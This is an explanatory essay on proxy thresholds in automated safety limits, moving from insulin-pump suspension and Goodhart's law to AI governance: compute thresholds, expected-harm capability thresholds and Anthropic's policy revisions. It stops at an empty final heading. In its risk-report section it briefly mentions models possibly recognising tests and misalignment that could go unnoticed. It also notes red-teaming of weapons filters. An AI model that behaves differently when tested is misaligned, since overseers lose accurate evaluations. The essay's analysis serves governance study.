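# Proxy thresholds in automated safety limits: gaming, displaced harm, false alarms and late measurement

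## What a proxy threshold is and how it can fail

An automated safety limit is a rule that triggers an action when a measured number crosses a set value. An insulin pump stops delivering insulin when a glucose sensor reads low. A stock exchange halts trading when prices fall by a fixed percentage. A program called a classifier scores requests to an AI model for danger and blocks those that score high enough. Some laws put extra duties on the developer of an AI model once its training has used more than a certain amount of computing. The set value is the *threshold*. The measured number is a *proxy*, which people use in place of the harm they care about, usually because they can't measure that harm directly or in time to act.

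Most of the difficulty with such limits arises because the proxy and the harm do not always move together. If they did, setting a limit would only require deciding how much harm to accept. The insulin pump is a good example of why they diverge, since it is a small device whose errors researchers have studied closely.

### Low-glucose suspend

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the cells, so they have to take it. A pump delivers it through a thin tube under the skin, with a small background dose all day (the basal dose) and larger doses at meals. Vettoretti and Facchinetti (2019), in *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps to automatically tune the basal insulin infusion*, give 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dl) as the safe range. Too little insulin sends glucose above that range, which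 damages the heart, kidneys, eyes and nerves over the years and can also bring on ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin sends glucose below it (hypoglycaemia), and a severe episode can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death. Hypoglycaemia is most dangerous at night, because sleep weakens the body's hormonal defence against low glucose and episodes often go unnoticed. According to Urakami (2020), in *Severe Hypoglycemia*, patients and their families failed to notice about half of the night-time episodes that researchers recorded in children.

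The harm is what low glucose does to the brain, but no pump measures that, or even blood glucose. The sensor, a fine electrode under the skin of the abdomen or arm, measures glucose in the interstitial fluid (the fluid between the cells), typically every five minutes. A calibration procedure, which on many sensors relies on fingerstick blood tests, then converts the signal into an estimate of blood glucose. The reading therefore uses glucose in the interstitial fluid as a proxy for blood glucose, which is itself a proxy for the effect on the brain.

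Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, sold outside the United States from 2009, was the first pump to act on such a reading by itself. The wearer sets a threshold for its safety limit, low-glucose suspend, between 40 and 110 mg/dl. When the reading falls below the threshold, the pump sounds an alarm. If the wearer does not respond, perhaps because he is asleep or unconscious, the pump stops the basal dose for two hours, then resumes it for four hours whatever the sensor reads. Medtronic added those four hours to prevent ketoacidosis, since a sensor stuck on a low reading could otherwise keep a person without insulin all night. Wearers can end the suspension at any time and often do. In the pump data that Vettoretti and Facchinetti review, about half of all suspensions lasted five minutes or less and only a tenth ran the full two hours. The American version, sold from 2013, had the same cycle but limited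 the threshold to between 60 and 90 mg/dl.

The threshold is only one part of this limit. The length of the stop and the rule for restarting also matter, and designers chose both to address a different harm from the one that triggers the stop.

### How the pump's limit goes wrong

A *false alarm* occurs when the limit acts though no harm was coming, and a *miss* occurs when harm comes and the limit does not act. Bad calibration can cause either. In one group of 24 patients, the pump suspended insulin more than once in the same night on 14 occasions. The next morning, glucose readings averaged 112 mg/dl on the sensors but 239 on fingerstick meters. The investigators blamed calibration error, so the pumps had most likely withheld insulin from people who were in no danger of low blood sugar.

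Falsely low readings can also mislead the wearer when no automatic stop is involved. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the US medical regulator, concerns Abbott sensors that read lower than the true blood glucose. According to the notice, people could respond to a wrong reading by eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths linked to the fault.

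Useful evidence on misses comes from Wei, Lunn and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement delay associated with the Guardian® RT continuous glucose monitoring system*. They kept twelve children and adolescents in a research clinic for 19 hours and compared an older Medtronic sensor with laboratory blood tests every 15 minutes. With the typical calibration, the sensor agreed with the blood tests at about 150 mg/dl and read too high below that. On their median figures, a steady blood glucose of 60 mg/dl would show as roughly 78, so a threshold of 70 would not trip. But the calibration varied a good deal from one six-hour period to the next, so the same sensor on the same person could read too low a few hours later.

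Even a perfectly calibrated glucose sensor reports changes late. *Detection delay* is the time between the start of a harmful change and the limit's response, and Wei and colleagues put the sensor's share of it at a median of 15.8 minutes. Glucose takes perhaps 5 to 10 minutes to pass from the blood into the fluid, and the rest of the sensor's delay comes from software that smooths the signal to remove noise. An unsmoothed signal would arrive sooner, but it would also fluctuate more and presumably cause more false alarms. The lag varies between sensors, and *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring into the future of pediatric medicine* gives a usual lag of 8 to 10 minutes, with reports of up to 45.

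How much a lag matters depends on how fast the blood is changing. In the model that Wei and colleagues use, the error is simply the rate of change multiplied by the delay:

error = 0.1 mmol/l per minute × 15.8 minutes = 1.58 mmol/l, or about 28 mg/dl

Their example has glucose rising, but the same arithmetic applies when it falls. If blood glucose were falling at that speed, which the device classes as very rapid, a reading of 60 mg/dl would mean a true value near 32 mg/dl.

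Stopping the pump does not remove the insulin already under the skin. Insulin in the blood peaks around an hour after a dose, so glucose can go on falling well after the suspension starts. For this reason, Vettoretti and Facchinetti conclude that a limit of this kind can shorten an episode of hypoglycaemia but cannot prevent one, and *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy* advises against using suspension as a treatment for hypoglycaemia. Later pumps forecast the glucose reading about 30 minutes ahead and stop before it reaches the limit. Forecasting further ahead would let them stop sooner, but the forecasts would be less accurate and cause more false alarms.

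Finally, a suspension that works as designed can still do harm. Glucose tends to climb when insulin is off for two hours, and the rule takes no account of how high it goes. *Displacement of harm* means reducing the harm a limit measures in a way that increases harm it does not measure. Sherr, Palau Collazo and colleagues (2013), in *Safety of nighttime 2-hour suspension of Basal insulin*, stopped the pumps of 17 people at random times of night. Glucose the next morning averaged 191 mg/dl, compared with 141 after ordinary nights, with no clinically important rise in ketones, the acids behind ketoacidosis. A wearer who wakes to the alarm and eats sugar while the insulin stays off corrects the same low twice, which can unintentionally push glucose higher. A few hours of moderately high glucose is still much less harmful than a seizure, and most doctors would accept the exchange. But displaced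 harm easily goes uncounted, and then nobody can judge whether the exchange was a good one.

### A limit that somebody gains by fooling

In all of these failures, nobody is trying to falsify the reading. A sleeper who rolls onto the sensor may lower the reading, but only by accident, and nobody benefits. A wearer who cancels a suspension overrides the limit openly and doesn't change the reading. The limit protects the same person who controls the device, so that person has every reason to want the reading to be accurate.

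*Gaming* means changing the proxy's reading on purpose without changing the harm it stands for, and it requires an agent with something to gain. In a hypothetical second case, a firm makes diesel engines and is allowed to sell only those that emit less than 80 units of nitrogen oxides in an official test. The harm is lung damage in people who live near roads, and the proxy is the test reading. The firm can fit a better exhaust system, which reduces both the reading and the harm. Or it can tune the engine to run clean only under test conditions, as Volkswagen did with software that recognised the test. This lowers the reading just as much, but the air on the road stays as dirty as before. The firm's choice will depend on what each option costs and how likely an inspector is to notice.

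Gaming is easy to confuse with displacement. Suppose the firm does cut nitrogen oxides on the road, but by a method that makes the engine burn more fuel and emit more carbon dioxide. This is displacement, because the nitrogen oxide reading is accurate but doesn't include the added carbon dioxide.

The firm's incentives also limit what an engineer can learn from past data. A glucose sensor's calibration error does not depend on whether a pump uses its readings, so an engineer can measure how often the sensor reads falsely low, install the limit, and expect about the same error rate afterwards. This inference fails for the engine test. The test reading may have been an excellent guide to pollution on the road before the law, because manufacturers had no reason to care about it, but the law gave them a reason.

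### Goodhart's law

Social scientists in different fields noticed this problem at roughly the same time, about half a century ago. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued, in work dating back to 1969, that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which may be a fair sign of what pupils know under ordinary teaching but lose that value once the scores become the aim. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version that most people now quote under his name, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern,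 who adapted a line from Keith Hoskin when writing about the auditing of British universities in 1997.

These are different claims. Campbell's is about people corrupting a measure. There is no mention of cheating in Goodhart's, and a regularity could collapse when used for control even if everyone behaved well. Strathern's is about targets and is the most sweeping, since taken literally it means that no measure stays good once it is used as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, complain that the term has become so broad that it is ambiguous, and offer a narrower definition. A *Goodhart effect*, in the sense that matters for safety limits, is the weakening of the link between a proxy and its goal once somebody uses the proxy for control.

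### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens. In their model, which is itself a threshold rule, a regulator cares about a goal G, can observe only a metric M, and permits every state of the world in which M exceeds some value c. An emissions law works the same way, except that readings must stay below a limit.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only noise in the measure. If M equals G plus a random error, selecting on M also selects on the error. Engines pass an emissions test partly because they are clean and partly because random error lowered their readings, so on average they are dirtier than their readings indicate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fleet averages 100 units, half of the variance in readings is noise, and both true emissions and noise are normally distributed. The best estimate of an engine's true emissions is then halfway between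 its reading and 100. An engine that reads 76 passes a limit of 80, but its expected emissions are 88. For a reading of 60 the estimate is 80, so the gap widens from 12 units to 20. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, treats this as the easiest of the four to handle, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it with Bayes' rule. The correction makes the estimate right on average but does not make the measure more precise, and Manheim and Garrabrant insist that no imperfect metric avoids the effect.

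In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal only over the range where somebody has checked it. For example, a crane might lock when its wind gauge passes a set speed. If the gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design range, the lock may fail in the storms it is meant for. The model can also be too simple even when the instrument is sound. A regulator might fit a straight line to data from ordinary engines and then approve only engines far outside that sample, where the true relationship curves away. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the old data contain no sign of the break. Glucose sensors have a related weakness. They lose accuracy when glucose is low or changing fast, which are the conditions in which low-glucose suspend has to act (Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka, 2011, *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*).

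*Causal* Goodhart arises from the regulator's own intervention. Suppose a city closes the street beside its air monitor whenever the reading crosses a limit. Traffic moves to the parallel streets and the reading drops, but the monitor no longer tracks the air that most residents breathe, because the closure affected the two differently. Nobody has cheated, and the city may have understood how the readings related to the air before it intervened. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a drastic intervention can therefore achieve less than a moderate one.

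*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, such as the engine firm that tunes for the test. Sometimes the agent exploits a metric that it knows the regulator will use. In other cases, the regulator creates the motive by attaching a reward or penalty to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant name this second type after the (possibly apocryphal) story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them. They write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The engine firm still wants profit and now also wants a low reading, but clean air is not part of its goal.

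The same act can be a different type of Goodhart failure depending on who relies on the measure. A teacher altering grades is an example of causal Goodhart if she relies on them herself, and of adversarial Goodhart if a school authority does. The mechanisms can also combine, as when a firm looks for an engine design for which the test's random error happens to be large and in its favour. Better instruments and more data help designers of limits deal with noise and unexplored ranges, but an adversary can study the better instruments too.

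### Limits and targets

A safety limit differs slightly from the target in Strathern's sentence. A *target* is a measure that someone is rewarded for pushing as far as possible, while a limit only has to be met. When the engine's reading, m, is below the legal limit, c, the firm has the right to sell, and lowering m further gains it nothing. If the firm instead received a subsidy for every unit of reduction, m would be a target, and the firm would keep lowering it until the next unit cost more than the subsidy.

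This matters because Goodhart effects grow with the pressure on the proxy. *Embedded Agency* observes that typical outcomes avoid extremal Goodhart effects and that trouble comes from optimising too hard. If most engines can meet a limit with ordinary engineering, they will still operate under familiar conditions, where the old link between the reading and harm has a fair chance of holding. A manufacturer will aim somewhat below the limit because readings vary from test to test, but it has no reason to go much further.

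Firms can still game a limit, because the whole reward comes from getting under it. For a firm at 81 units, just over the limit, a two-unit reduction gives access to the whole market, which is worth far more than any plausible subsidy for the same reduction. Slightly distorting the test would work as well as slightly improving the engine. We should therefore expect less distortion at the extremes and more close to the threshold, where it can show up as *bunching*, an excess of cases just on the permitted side. If no affordable engine can honestly meet the limit, the firm faces as much pressure as any target would create, at least until it passes. A regulator who lowers the limit every time most firms have met it also creates something close to a target over the years.

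## Three views on how a safety limit should be set

Anyone who writes a safety limit for AI models has to decide what to measure, where to set the threshold and what must happen when a model crosses it. The harms these limits are meant to prevent are large, and most have not happened yet. A model might help a criminal break into a company's network, help a small group make a biological weapon, or pursue aims its developers never intended. Nobody can measure such harms in advance, so any limit has to use a proxy.

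Regulators, researchers and companies hold three views on how to set a safety limit. The first is to set a threshold on something easy to measure and accept that it is only a rough guide to danger. The second is to estimate how much harm a model would cause and base the threshold on that estimate. The third is to avoid setting binding thresholds in advance and have the developer publish a reasoned assessment of the risk. Some people support more than one approach. Leonie Koessler, a researcher on AI governance, has argued for both simple thresholds and estimates of harm, for different purposes.

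### A line on something easy to measure

Developers train a model by running a huge amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. *Training compute* is the total number of operations this takes, and a *training-compute threshold* is the number of operations above which a model falls under extra rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

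According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach the European threshold.

Heim and Koessler's case for compute starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as training compute grows. A model with smaller errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous. Attackers as well as defenders can use skills such as finding software flaws, and people rely more on a capable model, so they lose more when it fails. The link weakens at each step, and Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

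Training compute has practical advantages as a measure. It is easy to calculate, and can be estimated before training starts because the developer has to plan and pay for the chips. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure to a regulator without revealing anything about the model's design. Training with more compute also costs more, so the rules fall mainly on developers who can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler think the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer that uses less compute to stay under the line will generally end up with a less capable model. This usually reduces the danger too, whereas the diesel firm in the earlier example could lower its test reading without polluting less.

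Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger than compute, but they can't be run before the model exists. The number of users, another candidate, is unknown until release. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute used only as a first filter. Above the compute threshold, a developer would have to tell the regulator about the model and examine it properly, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. They would also allow some precautionary safeguards to start at the threshold, as long as the developer can drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary.

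This modest role makes a crude proxy easier to defend. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time on paperwork and testing but can still sell the model. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the worse error, because the closer examination never starts. Heim and Koessler answer that most rules for AI should not depend on compute, and that some of those rules would catch small but dangerous models.

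Heim and Koessler are less sure where to set the threshold. It could be low enough to cover too many models or high enough to cover too few, and they see no firm evidence on how risk varies with compute. The right threshold also changes over time. By their figures, the compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year, so the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds amounted to only about 20 months of growth. The threshold may need to fall as better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. It may need to rise if regulators learn that models of a given size are harmless, or as cheaper computing brings smaller developers over it. There is also no agreed way to count compute. A recital in the European Act includes the compute used to refine a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, because in their data it usually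 added about 1% and developers repeat it many times for the same model.

### Why commit in advance

Another argument supports setting limits in advance, whatever they measure. A company that has spent a year and a great deal of money on a model wants to find that the model is safe. This can affect its conclusion even if nobody lies, because the evidence is usually mixed and people tend to examine evidence against the conclusion they want more severely than evidence for it. If the company sets the limit before it trains the model, it makes the hard choice before it knows which product the limit will hold back.

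Advance commitment also helps outsiders, who usually know less about a model than the company does. They can count the operations to settle a dispute over whether a training run used 10²⁵, but they can't settle whether a model is "too dangerous" that way.

For this to work, the measure must be clear enough that a reluctant company can't argue about the reading, and the company must be unable to change the threshold when it becomes inconvenient. Training compute meets the first condition well, despite the disagreement over how to count it. The second depends on who sets the threshold, since a company can rewrite its own policy but can't rewrite the AI Act by itself.

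### A line derived from expected harm

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker objected that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she pays too little attention to the thresholds' purpose as a first filter, which can be rough if a closer look follows. Still, their own figures give her some support. They estimate that refining a model after its main training run can bring gains equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more compute, yet they would count only the compute used in the main run. If the link between compute and ability weakens, the filter will miss more of the dangerous models, which will then get no closer look.

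One view is that a safety limit should be based on the harm it is meant to prevent. In 2024, Koessler and co-authors proposed that developers use expected harm as a common measure of misuse risks, and model how that harm would occur to decide where to set a *capability threshold*. This is the level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which stricter safeguards apply. The estimate of harm informs the threshold, but it does not by itself determine whether a company may release a model.

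Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to carry this out. They begin with the practical problem that the leading companies' thresholds are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's refers to what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a danger without settling on a threshold, and dropped the category in February 2026. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies read their policies correctly. Anterola and colleagues fear that competition will then push companies towards the weakest wording. A common unit would let an auditor compare the policies.

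Their unit is expected harm per year, which they calculate separately for each type of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

Expected annual harm is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm of a success. What matters for a limit is the difference between expected harm with and without the AI model. As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt some type of fraud 10,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Expected harm is $10 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $22.5 million, so the model has added $12.5 million.

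They then multiply the added harm by a number that depends on who can use the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1. Access for vetted customers only might count as 0.1, which in the example would cut the added harm to $1.25 million. Open weights, which let anyone download the model and strip out its safeguards, can count as more than 1. Accounting for access is an advantage over a compute threshold, which treats a model the same way no matter how many people can use it.

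### How much the estimates can bear

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. To estimate the chance of success, they use a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model completed it before 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Their central estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to restrict access until exposure fell to about 1.5% of the public level.

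They acknowledge that their values for attack volumes, success rates and the effect of restricting access are priors, or starting guesses, that they have not verified independently. The $500 billion estimate has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose the baseline figures for individual types of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, which matters because about 73% of the added harm comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, where they think defenders already use AI well.

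So they make only one firm claim, that the added harm from public access to such a model would exceed the $1 billion mark. This claim is more reliable than the precise figure. If the true cost of cybercrime were at the bottom of the interval, the added harm would still be about $13.6 billion. The central estimate would have to be nearly 70 times too high for the true harm to fall below the mark.

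The $1 billion threshold is harder to defend. It comes from a California law, SB 53, which uses that much damage in a single incident as one test of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year of attacks worldwide, most of them small, and acknowledge the difference. A billion dollars is only 0.2% of their baseline, so anything that made cybercriminals very slightly more productive would exceed the threshold, and plenty of ordinary software probably does. Even with an estimate of harm, somebody still has to decide how much harm a regulator should accept.

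Perhaps for these reasons, Anterola and colleagues do not base their proposed limit on the dollar figures. Stricter safeguards would start once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). The rule has to include the budget because models succeed more often with more tokens, and the tests have not found the point where this stops. They prefer "at all" to a figure such as 5% because they would have to defend a figure.

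They also want to prevent one lucky run from triggering the limit, so the rule acts only when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the type of interval they choose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so one lucky run would still trigger the limit. For one success in ten attempts, the lower end is about 0.25% at the usual 95% level. An auditor could easily fix this by requiring at least two successes, but would have to justify that number too.

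The most detailed attempt to derive a limit from harm ended with a fixed limit on something measurable. The harm model explains why the limit is worth having and which forms of release deserve attention, but the limit does not depend on it. The two approaches differ less in practice than in their supporters' arguments.

### No number for biology

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties in place of dollars, but decline to give a number. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, getting the materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so one very hard stage keeps the overall chance small. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has a one-in-two chance of planning an attack correctly and a one-in-10,000 chance of completing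 the remaining stages. A model that guaranteed correct planning would double the group's overall chance, but only from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000.

Existing tests mostly measure the stages where information is the obstacle, and models already do very well on some of these tests. The obstacles at the other stages are physical, or depend on hands-on skill that is hard to write down. Anterola and colleagues found no test specific to delivery. They also warn against taking much comfort from the hard stages, because an attacker who can't get materials by one route may have another, and laboratory automation and biological design tools are making some of the practical skills easier to replace.

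Modellers also have nothing to check their estimates for biological attacks against. Cybercrime leaves records of breaches and losses, so data can show that an estimate is wrong. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never succeeded in modern times, so modellers must rely on expert opinion about events that have not occurred. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from trials in which Anthropic measured how much a model helped people with laboratory protocols. People scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and the figures that Anterola and colleagues collect have no confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether the true value for Opus 4.5 was below 2.

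They do specify a future limit. It would take effect when the estimated rise in an attacker's chance of success passed a level fixed beforehand, perhaps a doubling, at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, and only if the rise came from the hard stages. The estimates it needs don't exist yet. They present the proposal as a diagnosis that shows researchers which measurements are missing. That is fair, since a vague threshold would hide the same gap. But a regulator who has to act this year can't apply this limit.

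Their third subject is the use of AI to speed up AI research. Here they propose a threshold based on the pace of progress, set at five times the trend for at least three months. They do not use expected harm because there is no past case from which to model it.

### Published assessments in place of binding lines

Anthropic's policy has moved in the opposite direction, away from limits that force a particular response. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, so that a model with certain dangerous abilities would require stricter protection against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The argument about motivated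 reasoning recommends this kind of commitment.

In a review of the policy's first year, published in its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the tight schedule led to rushed and poorer tests. The policy had also called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of models, but the company found that its methods could not predict abilities well enough to establish one. Extending the interval can be read as a sensible repair or as an early case of a company loosening a rule it had broken. Either way, outsiders could see the breach because the old rule was precise.

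Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. First, the company had found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it could tell that models had come near a threshold but not whether they had passed it. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the highest levels alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely need help from national security agencies.

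Biology was its main example of ambiguity. The company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, and by the time a laboratory trial has finished, developers have released stronger models. The complaint applies to thresholds that describe a level of ability, not to a count of operations, which is clear but further from the harm.

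Ambiguity alone would not have forced the change, because when Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a line, it assumed that it had. It applied its third-level safeguards on that basis in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. This approach is practical when the safeguard is a better filter on the model's answers, but much less so when it is a halt in development while competitors carry on. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that such a halt might not help, because if one developer stops and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

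The new policy keeps a table of capability thresholds but now has two columns for the responses to them. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which the company says it can't commit to doing alone. In place of fixed consequences, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself, and Risk Reports every three to six months. Each Risk Report describes what the models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections exist and how much risk remains, with outside review in some circumstances.

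Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of this approach. It breaks the argument about the risk that a model might be working against its developers into numbered claims, and gives the likelihood of each in words. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. The report then lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A compute threshold can't include a reservation like that. But "very unlikely" doesn't trigger any action, and two honest readers could disagree about what it permits.

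### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. His argument, which is more general than the company's announcement, is that a binding commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if its author foresaw the situation well enough to choose the right commitment. He thinks authors often won't foresee it well enough in a field that changes this fast. The commitment then makes it harder to do the right thing, and the company spends effort on a poor measure that it could have spent on a better one.

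He also expects staff who think a requirement unreasonable to try to satisfy its wording and neglect its purpose, which is a Goodhart effect inside the company. If finding that a model has crossed a line would mean a ruinous pause, he expects the people making that judgement to feel pressure to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky therefore disagrees with supporters of advance commitment, who expect a fixed consequence to protect the judgement from the company's interests. He thinks those interests will influence the judgement if the consequence is harsh.

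He still thinks commitments can be useful. By his account, the old policy pushed Anthropic to build much stronger defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons, and it might not have built those defences otherwise. That goal was hard but achievable. He found that the unachievable goals set for the highest levels led either to desperate attempts that were unlikely to work or to a quiet hope that the requirement would not apply soon. So he prefers ambitious but achievable goals, with public embarrassment as the penalty for missing them.

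Karnofsky also argues that a pause would probably come too early to alarm the world into action, as its supporters imagine it would. He thinks a company will lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before it can convince others that the model is dangerous. He expects that a company that stopped as soon as it could no longer show safety would look alarmist and lose ground to less careful rivals. He leaves open that a pause might someday be right, but opposes promising one in advance.

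### The reply that flexibility excuses the company

Critics answer that a company free to weigh everything afterwards can always find a reason to go ahead. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, counts the new policy among the signs that Anthropic has drifted from its principles, because it drops the commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. The blogger thezvi reports this complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strict filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. These sacrifices matter, but they don't bind the company in future, and the critics are objecting to the loss of a binding commitment.

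Both sides can cite Mythos. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI had a cyber threshold in April 2026, judged that GPT-5.5 had crossed it, and added safeguards as its policy required. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy no longer mentioned cyberattacks. Anthropic held the model back anyway. Defenders of flexibility can say that the company's judgement made up for a gap in its written policy, while critics can say that the public was relying on the company's goodwill.

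The threshold for novel biological weapons has a more troubling history. Its earlier wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes. In April 2026, as Anterola and colleagues recount, Anthropic acknowledged that on a literal reading Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave such help. It said this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording. It did so in May, in version 3.3; according to Anthropic's log, the change was meant to track the danger better. The threshold now covers models that could stand in for the small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

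The new wording is more precise, and the old wording may well have been a poor proxy. But Anthropic changed the threshold after its models had, on a plain reading, crossed it. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company is correcting a bad threshold or avoiding a good one, since it would give the same explanation either way. This is the strongest evidence for the critics here, and it would be weaker if someone other than Anthropic had approved the change.

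Karnofsky responds to some of this. He doubts that any leading company would have stopped on its own because of such a policy, so he thinks admitting this does little harm. A developer with no interest in safety would have abandoned the commitment once it became expensive. He expects readers to compare the companies' actual reports and to shame the poor ones. This depends on readers with the skill and access to find the faults. Some such readers exist. According to thezvi, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low.

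Self-grading looks weaker. One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the outside hackers it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, and that the test of success was a report comparing its findings with the hackers'. To Anthropic's credit, the goal was specific enough that it could have failed, but the company both chose the goal and judged the result.

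### What later versions of the policy changed

Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and some of the changes restored a little structure. Version 3.1 tightened the definition of the threshold for automated AI research and stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that elects some of the company's directors, to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

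That research threshold is now fairly exact, at least as written. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects the rate of AI progress to double, so that two years' progress happens in one, and could plausibly attribute much of the doubling to automation. If progress normally multiplied the effective scale of models by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

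On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but said this was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. A limit that can be triggered by a forecast has a chance of taking effect in time. But outsiders can check an observation far more easily than an expectation, and here the company was judging its own expectations.

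The finding did not oblige Anthropic to stop, but later that month the company postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay and described six weeks as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic therefore slowed down without a binding limit, but it chose the timing and length of the delay itself.

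Amodei (2026) does not argue that this is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it. According to Mathur's summary, Amodei wants a law requiring developers to assess the risks before they train or use a new model, with compulsory independent testing and a regulator able to block the model. The company would still publish its assessment but would no longer have the final say on it. The regulator would need a way to decide which developers must submit an assessment, and a compute threshold is an obvious candidate.

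### Four questions that divide the views

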